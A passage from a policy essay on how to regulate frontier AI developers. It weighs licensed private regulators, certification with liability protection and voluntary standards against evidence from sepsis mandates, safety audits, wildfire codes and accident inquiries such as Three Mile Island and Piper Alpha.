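An auditor's veto adds a minimum standard to the developer's own judgement about risk if the auditor can only reject a model. If courts and regulators treat the auditor's approval as proof that the model is safe, the audit replaces that judgement. In either case, an auditor without agreed criteria has to decide for itself how much risk is tolerable. It may also be reluctant to reject a model from a developer that chose it and pays its fees.

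### Private regulators that compete for developers' business

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private firms to check frontier AI developers. Anthropic is one of those developers, so it would be subject to the scheme.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government first sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then develop ways of achieving it and apply for licences. Every company covered by the law must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulator can impose requirements and fines on the company. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

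The proposal is meant to solve two problems. Legislatures and agencies lack the technical skill to write detailed requirements, while private standards bodies lack the democratic authority to make value judgements. Hadfield and Clark contrast AI with steamboat boilers, for which the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards in 1836. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so engineers could be left to work out the details. But people disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination by an AI system, so Hadfield and Clark want publicly accountable officials to decide such matters.

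Their example for frontier AI is the risk that a model helps terrorists make biological weapons. The government would require each developer to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A government-appointed expert group would decide whether a red-teaming company's methods justified "high confidence" that the models it had tested would not give such help. At first the group would also define "high confidence", and more precise requirements could follow.

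Competition between private regulators could easily become a race to be the most lenient. Hadfield and Clark answer that a regulator has to achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep its licence, so it can compete only on cost and efficiency. Its rivals also have a reason to expose it if it cheats. But they accept that this fails if the government doesn't oversee the regulators. As examples of poor oversight, they cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, and the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

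A market of licensed regulators seems better suited to banks or self-driving cars than to frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies can't support a competitive one. Even with five developers and three regulators, a regulator with two clients would lose half its income if one left. A regulator with 100 banks as clients could be strict with one of them without risking much of its income.

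The outcomes that matter most for frontier AI are also too rare to measure. Suppose a good regulator's clients cause a catastrophe once in 100 years on average, and a bad regulator's clients once in 20. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95% under the good regulator and 77% under the bad one, so the government could learn very little from a clean record. It would have to judge the regulators' methods, as the expert group does in the bioweapons example, which requires much of the expertise it wanted the regulators to provide.

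One advantage of licensing private regulators is that each country could decide which ones to approve, and a developer could sell in several countries by satisfying one regulator that they all accept. This would give Portugal some say over models sold there. It would do less to protect a hospital in Lisbon from attack, because the attacker could use a model sold somewhere with weaker requirements.

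Private regulators could take over much of a developer's judgement about methods. Whether their requirements would set a minimum for that judgement or replace it depends on the developer's legal liability once it has met them. A developer that could still be sued or fined for a danger the regulator missed would have a reason to keep looking for dangers itself.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

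Ball borrows much of this design but makes it voluntary. A public commission would license several private bodies to write standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers every year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, when someone else misused its model.

Ball argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone, whose providers don't have to compensate the victims of their customers' crimes. For example, a fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company. He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to set safety rules, because judges and juries without technical knowledge would base them on whichever cases happened to reach court. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims.

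The comparison with telephones is limited because a phone company doesn't normally choose how much its network helps a burglar, whereas an AI developer makes that choice when it trains its model and selects safeguards. However, as Ball points out, many platform industries are also heavily regulated, so the analogy could equally support binding standards in place of lawsuits.

The commission could discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier by revoking a negligent certifier's licence. All of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong.

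The threat of revocation works only if it is credible. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer £20 million a year, and protection from lawsuits is worth £300 million to it. If there is a 5% chance each year that the certifier loses its licence and the developer loses its protection, the expected cost to the developer is £15 million, so it still chooses the lenient certifier. At 10%, the expected cost is £30 million, so it chooses a stricter one. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence and expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument, intended for serious misconduct.

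To keep certifiers independent, he suggests rules that could limit the share of their staff who had worked in the industry, keep recent employees of developers off their boards, or require staff to sell their shares in AI companies.

Ball's proposal comes closest of those here to letting certification replace the developer's judgement. It covers harms such as break-ins by users, so a certified developer would have much less reason to exceed the standard. Ball's certifiers would therefore need to set a higher minimum than Shavell's modest one. They would also be deciding how much risk strangers must bear before any legislature had settled that question.

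Developers would still face some legal pressure, because the protection wouldn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. A developer that released the 6-point model after its staff had found a serious attack that the trial missed might well count as reckless. It would be harder to hold a developer liable if it had stopped looking for attacks after the trial.

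Ball also considers limiting full protection from liability to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million. A large developer could pay for a harm somewhat above that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit would still encourage caution. But this would remove liability for ordinary break-ins, where it works best.

Because the scheme is voluntary, it doesn't set a minimum standard for the whole industry. A developer that found certification too expensive could stay out and accept the risk of litigation.

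### Voluntary standards under the threat of law

Mueller and Yoo would rely mainly on voluntary standards, developed by consensus among companies, academics and civil society groups. They don't claim that this is ideal, but they argue that people should compare it with existing governments rather than with a hypothetical regulator that is well informed, fast-moving and accountable.

In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device designed to let law enforcement read encrypted messages. The government abandoned it within a few years, after a researcher found serious flaws in it and few people adopted it. Wi-Fi became the usual way to connect devices to local networks, ahead of Bluetooth, because it had better range and speed. Standards bodies compete too. Early web developers founded a new one because they were frustrated with the slow progress of an existing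 one.

These examples are more persuasive for compatibility than for safety. Someone who buys a device with a poor wireless connection soon notices, but a customer who buys a model that helps hackers attack other people may never find out. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some AI standards would impose costs on companies without immediately benefiting them.

They give several reasons to expect companies to comply anyway. Courts may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and the public may turn on companies that choose a weak standard over a stricter one with broader support. Governments can also punish companies that falsely claim to follow a standard. Above all, companies may adopt strict standards to avoid binding regulation.

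That last reason applies only if the government could plausibly regulate. Mueller and Yoo see growing hostility to federal agencies in the United States as a reason to prefer private standards, but the same hostility makes the threat of regulation less believable. Developers who think a binding law is unlikely have little reason to adopt costly standards to avoid one.

Capture is a problem here too. Large companies employ full-time standards specialists, while civil society groups may not be able to afford to take part. Companies can use their greater technical knowledge to hide self-serving choices in a standard, or to raise smaller rivals' costs. Mueller and Yoo think that careful rules about participation, together with government support, can reduce these problems. Those measures may let outsiders contribute, but outsiders still couldn't veto the companies' decisions about which standards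 to adopt.

In this system, developers still decide what is safe. A voluntary standard does not initially set a minimum requirement or replace their judgement, but it may come to serve as a rough minimum if courts use it to decide what reasonable care requires.

### Would binding standards come too soon?

Mueller and Yoo's main objection to government standards is that they would lock immature practices into law. A company has to follow a mandatory specification even after someone finds a better method, and it can't experiment with alternatives without breaking the law. This objection is strong against a rule that prescribes one way of testing or training a model, but weaker against a rule that every trial must include at least 1,000 people per group, because developers could still run any other tests they liked.

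A regulator can also grant waivers to developers with better methods, as Mueller and Yoo mention in a footnote. Schuett and colleagues warn against premature detail in voluntary standards as well as in laws, so leaving standards to private bodies doesn't remove that problem.

Waiting also has a drawback, because developers continue to release models under their own rules. Mueller and Yoo themselves consider detailed specifications for AI inevitable, since courts will work them out after accidents if nobody writes them first. If they are right, a legislature that waits is partly choosing to let courts write the rules.

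Another objection is that standards protect established companies, because small firms can't easily afford specialists to work out what a vague law requires or to comply with a detailed one. Schuett and colleagues avoid much of this problem by regulating only companies that develop frontier systems. However, Ball expects the cost of any given capability to fall about tenfold in a year, so a law that applied to every model above a fixed level of capability might cover only £100 million projects at first, but £10 million projects a year later. Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of particular models, which would spare small firms but could miss a newcomer with a dangerous model.

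Another worry is that filling in forms for an inspector takes engineers away from looking for new dangers. Schuett and colleagues list a box-ticking attitude among the drawbacks of rules. But principles also produce paperwork, because a developer has to show that it has met them, and a long safety case can be as uninformative as a completed checklist. Some of the paperwork is also useful. Without a record of how many people took part in the trial and how hard the red team tried, neither a regulator nor an auditor could tell whether a result of 6 points came from careful testing.

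## Trials and natural experiments on mandated protocols outside AI

Nobody has compared the harm from premature AI rules with the harm from letting developers judge risk themselves, so policy analysts have to guess which is worse. Researchers have made roughly this kind of comparison in medicine, workplace safety, pollution control and house building. Some ran randomised trials, in which chance decides who has to follow the rule, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Others used natural experiments, comparing places or periods that a law happened to treat differently. A natural experiment can cover every hospital in a state, but it is harder to separate the law's effect from other changes.

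### Replacing doctors' judgement in septic shock

Septic shock is a dangerous failure of the circulation that follows an infection. In 2001, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues tested a six-hour protocol for it, called early goal-directed therapy, in a trial of 263 patients at one American hospital. The protocol required staff to insert a catheter into a large central vein, monitor pressure and oxygen there, and give fluids, drugs and blood transfusions until the readings reached fixed targets. *Management of septic shock* (Cabrera and Pinsky, 2015) reports that 30.5% of patients on the protocol died, compared with 46.5% on standard therapy. American and European professional societies recommended the protocol in guidelines from 2004.

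Expert opinion would have supported a health ministry that made the protocol compulsory that year. About a decade later, three much larger trials repeated the comparison in 138 hospitals. They randomly assigned each patient to the protocol or to usual care, in which doctors decided for themselves. The protocol determined much of the treatment for six hours, so these trials come closer than any other study here to testing what happens when a rule replaces an expert's judgement.

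*Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock* (Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues, 2015) reports the English trial, ProMISe, and gives comparable results for the other two trials. The size of the Australasian trial, ARISE, comes from the review *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock*. A relative risk of 1 would mean the protocol did not change the death rate.

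| Trial | Hospitals | Patients analysed | Relative risk of death within 90 days under the protocol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS | 31 in the United States | 1,341 | 0.94 (0.77 to 1.15) |
| ARISE | 51 in Australia and New Zealand | 1,591 | 0.98 (0.80 to 1.21) |
| ProMISe | 56 in England | 1,243 | 1.01 (0.85 to 1.20) |

ProCESS also tested a simpler protocol that didn't require the catheter. Within 60 days, 21.0% of patients on the full protocol had died in hospital, compared with 18.2% on the simpler one and 18.9% under usual care. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

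Rowan, Angus and colleagues (2017), in *Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock*, pooled 3,723 patients from the three trials. Within 90 days, 24.9% of patients on the protocol and 25.4% of those under usual care had died. The odds ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.14. At a usual-care death rate of 25.4%, that interval corresponds to death rates of about 22% to 28% under the protocol, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. Patients on the protocol spent slightly longer in intensive care and cost more to treat. The sickest patients did no better on the protocol than under usual care.

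Improved usual care is a better explanation than poor compliance. In England, at least, adherence was between 86% and 95%. Every ProMISe patient received antibiotics before randomisation, and in ProCESS even the usual-care patients received an average of 2.1 litres of fluid before randomisation and another 2.3 litres during the six hours. Expected mortality under usual care in ProMISe was 40%, but actual mortality was only 29%. Doctors had apparently already adopted the simple parts of good sepsis care, so the trials measured what the rest of the protocol added.

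Cabrera and Pinsky doubt that most community emergency departments give that much fluid. ProCESS took place in academic hospitals, where doctors are probably among the least likely to need a protocol.

The delegation model predicts roughly this result, because in it a fixed rule beats an informed expert only if the expert's bias is large. An emergency doctor has little to gain from treating septic shock badly, while a developer deciding whether to release a model has a good deal more to gain from the wrong decision. The trials are therefore evidence against replacing the judgement of well-informed people who want the right outcome, but much weaker evidence against replacing that of people with a stake in the wrong one.

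They also show the danger of writing rules from thin evidence. The guidelines rested mainly on one trial in one hospital. A compulsory version would have imposed catheters and transfusion targets on patients for a decade, at extra cost, before anyone showed that they were unnecessary. A committee that wrote an AI testing protocol from one developer's results would run a similar risk.

### A compulsory minimum in New York

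New York took a different approach in 2013, combining minimum treatment requirements with a management-based standard. It required every acute care hospital to adopt a sepsis protocol but left much of the design to the hospital. The review *Recent advances in understanding and managing sepsis* lists the minimum for the first three hours: take blood cultures, measure lactate (a sign of poor circulation) and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Hospitals also had to give fluids within six hours to patients whose circulation was failing, train their staff, and report compliance and outcomes to the state.

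Kahn, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults*, compared sepsis mortality in New York with that in Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, using 1,012,410 admissions to 509 hospitals between 2011 and 2015. By the tenth quarter under New York's rules, mortality there was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected (confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). If that estimate is right, the rules were saving about one sepsis patient in 30.

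The estimated effect depends on how much mortality would have been expected to fall without the rule. Before any adjustment, mortality fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states, so it fell 1.4 points more in New York. The adjusted estimates average about 2.2 points over the ten quarters. They are larger partly because mortality had been falling more slowly in New York before 2013, and the model projects that difference forward. If New York was about to catch up anyway, the adjusted estimates overstate the rule's effect. When Kahn and colleagues compared New York only with states that had similar earlier trends, the estimates were slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

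The timing is also a little odd, because the estimated effect was already 2.0 points in April to June 2013, although the state issued the rules only in May. A new protocol rarely works that fast, even if some hospitals started early. The rules probably saved lives, but the 3.2-point estimate seems more likely to be too high than too low.

New York also had more room to improve, since its patients had been dying at a higher rate. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the rule may mostly have corrected poor care, and that states with better hospitals might gain less. A minimum standard should work this way, and one for AI might greatly improve safety at a careless developer but change very little at one that already exceeds it.

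New York's mandate may have slowed doctors in dropping a practice just as the evidence turned against it, a side effect relevant to any field where methods change quickly. Doctors in the other four states sharply reduced their use of central catheters around the time a large trial cast doubt on goal-directed therapy. New York's doctors cut back much less, leaving a gap of 4.8 points by the tenth quarter. Kahn and colleagues think the regulations may have offset the trial's influence.

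The study covers only sepsis patients, so it can't show whether the mandate harmed other patients. HCPLive's *Impact of New York Sepsis Mandates* quotes commentator Kyriacou's warning that compliance takes staff and money, which hospitals might divert from other critical care. AI developers have a limited number of safety engineers, so binding standards could similarly divert them from other safety work.

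### A federal measure with no visible effect

In October 2015, the federal government began requiring hospitals to report how often they completed a similar bundle of sepsis treatments, known as SEP-1. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) followed 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals from two years before the change to two years after it.

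Lactate testing increased immediately after SEP-1 took effect, but the share of patients who died in hospital or were discharged to hospice was 20.3% before and 20.4% after. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics was already rising, and SEP-1 didn't change that trend.

Rhee and colleagues conclude that the measure did not improve outcomes, but their evidence is not decisive. The adjusted odds ratio for an immediate change in mortality is 0.94, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.29. With a starting mortality of 20.3%, that interval corresponds to rates from about 15% to 25%, a range that includes a fall as large as New York's. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals without the measure. Still, the flat death rate does not suggest a large benefit.

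The federal rule, SEP-1, required hospitals only to report whether they had completed the bundle, whereas New York also required staff training, a protocol in every hospital and reporting of outcomes. Average compliance with the full SEP-1 bundle was 49% in 2017 (Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019, *State-level hospital compliance with and performance in the Centers for Medicaid*). In New York, compliance with the three-hour bundle rose from 53.4% to 64.7% (*Decoding Sepsis*). The bundles differ, so these figures are not directly comparable, but compliance was far from universal under both mandates.

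Lactate testing improved, but a hospital can easily order a blood test and prove that it did so, and the test itself doesn't treat the patient. Similarly, a developer under a reporting rule could run more tests without changing which models it releases.

Rhee and colleagues offer another explanation for New York's success. When hospitals look harder for sepsis, they find milder cases, and the death rate falls even if treatment stays the same. This is plausible, but the New York study's figures give it limited support. Quarterly sepsis admissions rose by 21% in New York and by 24% in the comparison states, so extra diagnoses could explain New York's relative gain only if its additional patients were milder cases than those elsewhere.

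Their point about hospices is harder to dismiss. Under SEP-1, deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, while discharges to hospices rose from 6.3% to 7.2%. A study that counted only hospital deaths, as the New York study did, would have found an improvement. The New York study found no rise in transfers to nursing and rehabilitation facilities, which is reassuring, but that finding does not cover hospices.

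### Why the trials and New York's results differ

At face value, three trials found no benefit from a sepsis protocol, while a natural experiment in New York found a substantial one. Part of the difference may come from the natural experiment's weaker design. A trial is usually more reliable than a natural experiment when both test the same thing.

But the trials tested a different intervention from New York's rule. They began after doctors had recognised the danger and given antibiotics, and tested whether a detailed protocol improved on the doctors' judgement from then on. New York's rule aimed largely to get every patient to that point. The trials also took place in hospitals that had agreed to take part in research, while the state's rule reached hospitals that might never have volunteered. It is quite possible that a simple minimum requirement saves lives in the worst hospitals while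 a detailed protocol adds nothing in good ones.

That would favour requiring every developer to run a large enough break-in trial before anyone tries to prescribe how a skilled red team should spend each hour.

### When experts depart from the rule

If experts depart from a rule because they know something its writers didn't, enforcing it will make their decisions worse. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) examined this in the treatment of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Blood-thinning drugs prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors must decide which patients should take them. The researchers searched doctors' notes to identify when each doctor began using a guideline. Doctors' prescriptions moved towards the guideline once they began using it, but many still departed from it.

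In a 2020 version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues estimate that keeping to an optimal rule would prevent 47% more strokes without causing any more haemorrhages. So large an improvement would not be possible if doctors mostly had good reasons for departing from the rule. The doctors had met the patients, while the rule used only a few facts about them, so this is fairly strong evidence that knowing more about a case does not guarantee a better decision.

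The 47% figure comes from a statistical model, however, and nobody has tested the rule by requiring doctors to follow it. The figure also describes the best rule the researchers could find, which may differ from the one a committee would write. Atrial fibrillation is common and has a long record of treatment and outcomes, without which nobody could have worked out the best rule.

Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, examined whether patients' treatment in Sweden followed 63 medication guidelines. Adherence was 54.4% among patients with no doctor in the family, but 3.8 percentage points lower among doctors and their close relatives. A doctor treating her own child has a strong reason to choose the right treatment and probably knows the guideline.

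The doctors may have known when a guideline didn't fit, or they may have trusted themselves too much. We can't tell which from the difference in adherence alone, because it doesn't show whose health turned out better. But experts evidently do behave like Raz's expert pharmacologist, at least in deferring less when the decision is personal. Developers' engineers, rightly or wrongly, can be expected to resist a standard for the same reason.

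### Adopting a rule on paper

A rule can also fail because people follow it without paying attention to its purpose. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals in eight cities around the world, where surgical teams began pausing to confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% of 3,955 afterwards, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

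Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used such a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

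One plausible explanation is that the first eight hospitals had chosen to take part and worked with the researchers to introduce the checklist, while many of Ontario's surgeons simply ticked the boxes. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but a completed form doesn't prove that anyone thought about the items on it. They also had fewer deaths to prevent, and three months may be too short for habits to change. The confidence interval includes a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of dying, so Urbach and colleagues didn't show that the checklist was useless.

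A compulsory AI standard could produce the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues describe. If a law requires a developer to hold a red-teaming exercise, the developer can comply by holding one in which nobody tries very hard. The results of developers who adopted a standard enthusiastically are therefore a poor basis for estimating the benefit of making it compulsory.

### Inspections, and who pays the auditor

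California's workplace safety regulator chooses some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the regulator hadn't chosen. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales or firms' survival.

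Both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the difference came from inspection. The study is therefore good evidence for inspection but poor evidence about the rules. The inspectors might have been enforcing excellent standards, or their visits might just have made managers pay attention to safety.

Levine told Congress that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which means that before inspectors visited, employers had been overlooking precautions that would have saved them money. This conflicts with the assumption, in Shavell's argument for liability, that a company facing the costs of an accident will take sensible care.

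Audits work only if the auditor is willing to report violations. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and traditionally each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year trial that changed this arrangement for a randomly selected group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. The other plants kept the old arrangement.

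Duflo and colleagues describe how auditors under the old arrangement routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The new system made the reports more accurate, and *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a Harvard Business School summary for managers, puts the reduction in falsely favourable audits at 80%. The plants under the new system also went on to pollute less.

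The limit was binding on both groups of plants throughout. A law that fixes a 10-point limit for break-ins could fail in the same way, with evaluators chosen by developers reporting a suspicious number of models at 9 points. Hadfield and Clark's scheme and Ball's both let developers choose who checks them. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that auditors have a strong incentive to be lenient when those they audit choose and pay them. The threat of losing a licence would have to outweigh that incentive.

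The trial changed the assignment, the payment and the rechecking all at once, so it can't show which part of the reform caused the results. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's abilities. A second team could repeat a break-in trial only if the developer gave it the same access to the model and enough time to learn to use it well.

### When neighbours bear the harm

A fire-resistant roof protects neighbouring houses as well as the one it covers, since fire can spread between them. Owners have little reason to consider their neighbours' benefit when deciding how much to spend. California tightened its building rules for wildfire areas after the deadly Oakland fire of 1991 and later applied them to new homes across the state's danger zones.

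Baylis and Boomhower (2026), in *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, measured the effect of wildfire building rules using data on American homes exposed to wildfires since 2000. According to *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* (2022), NBER's summary of an earlier version of the paper, California homes built after 2008 under the statewide rules were 40% less likely to burn down in a wildfire than homes built in 1990. To account for possible improvements in building over time, Baylis and Boomhower also compared homes of the same age in places with and without the rules. They found that the rules protected neighbouring houses as well.

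This is the best evidence here for a mandate over private choice, because it compares the mandate with what owners and builders did when left to themselves. The Lever's *Protecting Homes From The Next Climate Firestorm* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "market failures as opposed to a lack of cost-effectiveness" explain why few people took these precautions voluntarily. Besides the neglected benefit to neighbours, Baylis and Boomhower point to owners who misjudge the risk and to problems in insurance markets. All of these have counterparts in frontier AI. However, the 40% figure applies only once a wildfire reaches the house, so the same rule may cost more than it saves where fires are rare.

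After the Bhopal disaster, the main American chemical trade association introduced Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice for its members, without a government mandate. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members were, if anything, improving more slowly.

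Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion from data on more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. It is hard to be sure that membership caused the difference, because companies chose whether to join, and those with growing pollution problems might have been keener to join something reassuring. The researchers used statistical methods to correct for this, but such corrections are less convincing than random assignment.

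In a companion paper, the same two researchers estimated that membership reduced industrial accidents by about two-thirds. The contrast makes sense if self-regulation works better when a company would suffer from its own failure. An explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its employees, but the harm from air pollution falls mostly on other people, as does the harm from a model that helps attackers break into a hospital. A voluntary code might therefore work well at preventing failures in a developer's own systems but much less well at protecting strangers.

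### How far frontier AI resembles these fields

In each of these fields, the same situation comes up thousands of times. The pooled analysis of the septic shock trials covered 3,723 patients, about a quarter of whom died, and it still could not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Frontier developers release far fewer models than that, and everyone hopes disasters will be much rarer than deaths from septic shock.

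Suppose that one release in 100 leads to a serious disaster when developers judge risk for themselves, and that a binding standard would cut this to one in 200. A trial would need about 4,700 releases under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Nobody will ever run such a trial, so a legislature that waited for this kind of evidence would wait until frontier AI was no longer new, or until enough disasters had happened to show the difference.

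The cases also change faster in AI. Septic shock was much the same illness in 2015 as in 2001, yet experts revised their view of the best treatment in that time. A frontier model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and attackers, unlike wildfires, can study a published standard for gaps. These differences make it riskier to lock in a detailed protocol for AI than for sepsis, where locking one in in 2004 would already have been a mistake.

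On the other hand, developers' incentives look more like those of Gujarat's factories than those of emergency doctors. The interventions that did best in these studies, such as wildfire codes and independent pollution audits, applied to people who could profit while others bore the harm. This pattern is suggestive at most, because it rests on a handful of studies with very different outcomes. Still, it means the disappointing septic shock results are a poor guide to what would happen if a standard constrained a company that profits from selling AI models.

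Some parts of AI oversight recur often enough to test. A regulator could repeat the Gujarat experiment on AI evaluations by assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second team redo the tests. Each repeated test would show immediately whether the original result was too favourable, so the regulator wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. If 40% of developer-funded evaluations overstated a model's safety, compared with 10% of centrally funded ones, about 30 evaluations of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

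## What accident inquiries found about rule-following and developers' discretion

When disasters are too rare to study in a controlled trial, the most detailed evidence comes from inquiries into the few that have happened. Inquiries can often compel testimony and the release of documents, so they can trace how a rule, or the lack of one, contributed to an accident. They can't show how many accidents the same rule prevented, because they only examine cases where something went wrong.

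Suppose 900 of 1,000 plants follow a standard and 100 ignore it. If 1% of the first group and 5% of the second have a serious accident, there will be nine inquiries into plants that followed the standard and five into plants that didn't. Someone who read all fourteen reports might blame the standard, although the plants that followed it had one-fifth of the risk.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misread another instrument as showing too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped.

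The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed the plant, which Metropolitan Edison operated. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. According to Time's *Energy*, Kemeny's commission found that the company's staff training met the NRC's standards, but that those standards were "shallow" and "inadequate for responding to the accident".

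Kemeny and his colleagues traced part of the problem to the regulators' focus on large, sudden pipe breaks, which only automatic equipment can handle in time. Regulators had paid less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and whose outcome depends much more on what the operators do. In 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve, and escaped serious damage partly because their reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

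The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it hadn't made overall safety its first priority. The NRC could label a problem that affected several plants "generic" and license each plant without solving it, so a shared flaw might delay fewer licences than a flaw in a single plant.

The commission concluded that people in the industry and at the NRC had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. It thought rules as long and complicated as the NRC's could reduce safety, because complying with them took so much attention. A developer could make the same mistake with a 10-point limit on break-ins. Its staff might spend months getting the score down to 9 and never ask whether the model could help someone shut down a network without breaking in.

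But Metropolitan Edison did not follow every rule at Three Mile Island. The NRC proposed fining the company $155,000, the legal maximum, for safety violations. The evidence against the rules is strongest on training, where the company did what the NRC asked and its operators were still unprepared.

### Piper Alpha and the change to safety cases

Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the British North Sea, run by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas liquids leaked out and exploded, and the fire that followed destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 men.

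Occidental had a permit system that was meant to prevent this mistake, but its staff often departed from it. An inspector from the Department of Energy had visited the platform the month before and had not noticed these departures. The department was responsible both for getting oil out of the North Sea quickly and for the safety of the workers.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the department's rules as well as its inspections. The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* reports his view that the department's legislative approach had held back offshore safety by "many years". The department had kept to narrow, detailed rules under a 1971 Act, while onshore law had moved towards general objectives. The Act was a response to the sinking of the drilling rig Sea Gem.

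Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, explained his reasoning with the 1862 disaster at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, where a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, Parliament required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. This was an excellent rule, since every mine needs a second way out. But a major accident at a chemical plant or on an oil platform usually comes from several faults coinciding, and is unlikely to recur exactly. Operators therefore need to search systematically for what could go wrong on their own site.

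Cullen worried that detailed rules, often criticised for going out of date, may also weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. He recommended that the main offshore regulations set objectives, with detailed rules kept for some matters. After Piper Alpha, for instance, the law required platforms to have emergency shutdown valves, whatever the cost.

Operators also had to write a safety case for each installation. From the end of November 1995, no installation could legally operate unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. An operator that then failed to follow its own procedures could face prosecution. Cullen described this as self-regulation "fenced with criminal sanctions".

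The reform after Piper Alpha gave operators more freedom over methods but also gave the regulator a veto, so it isn't an argument for trusting operators. A frontier developer that writes its own safety policy has similar freedom. It would face a similar check only if a regulator had to accept the policy and the developer couldn't loosen it alone.

There is some evidence that the reform worked, but it is weaker than it looks. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported "a substantial reduction in risk", at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. But HSE was evaluating its own regime, and the risk figures came from a limited number of the operators' own safety cases. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other twelve gave most of the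 credit to Cullen's report. Piper Alpha had frightened the whole industry, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

Managers generally supported safety cases but found the process bureaucratic. One complained about having to write separate cases for installations with identical designs. Companies often hired outside contractors to calculate the risks, mainly because they lacked the expertise. That weakens one of the main arguments for safety cases, which is that writing one makes the operator understand its own hazards.

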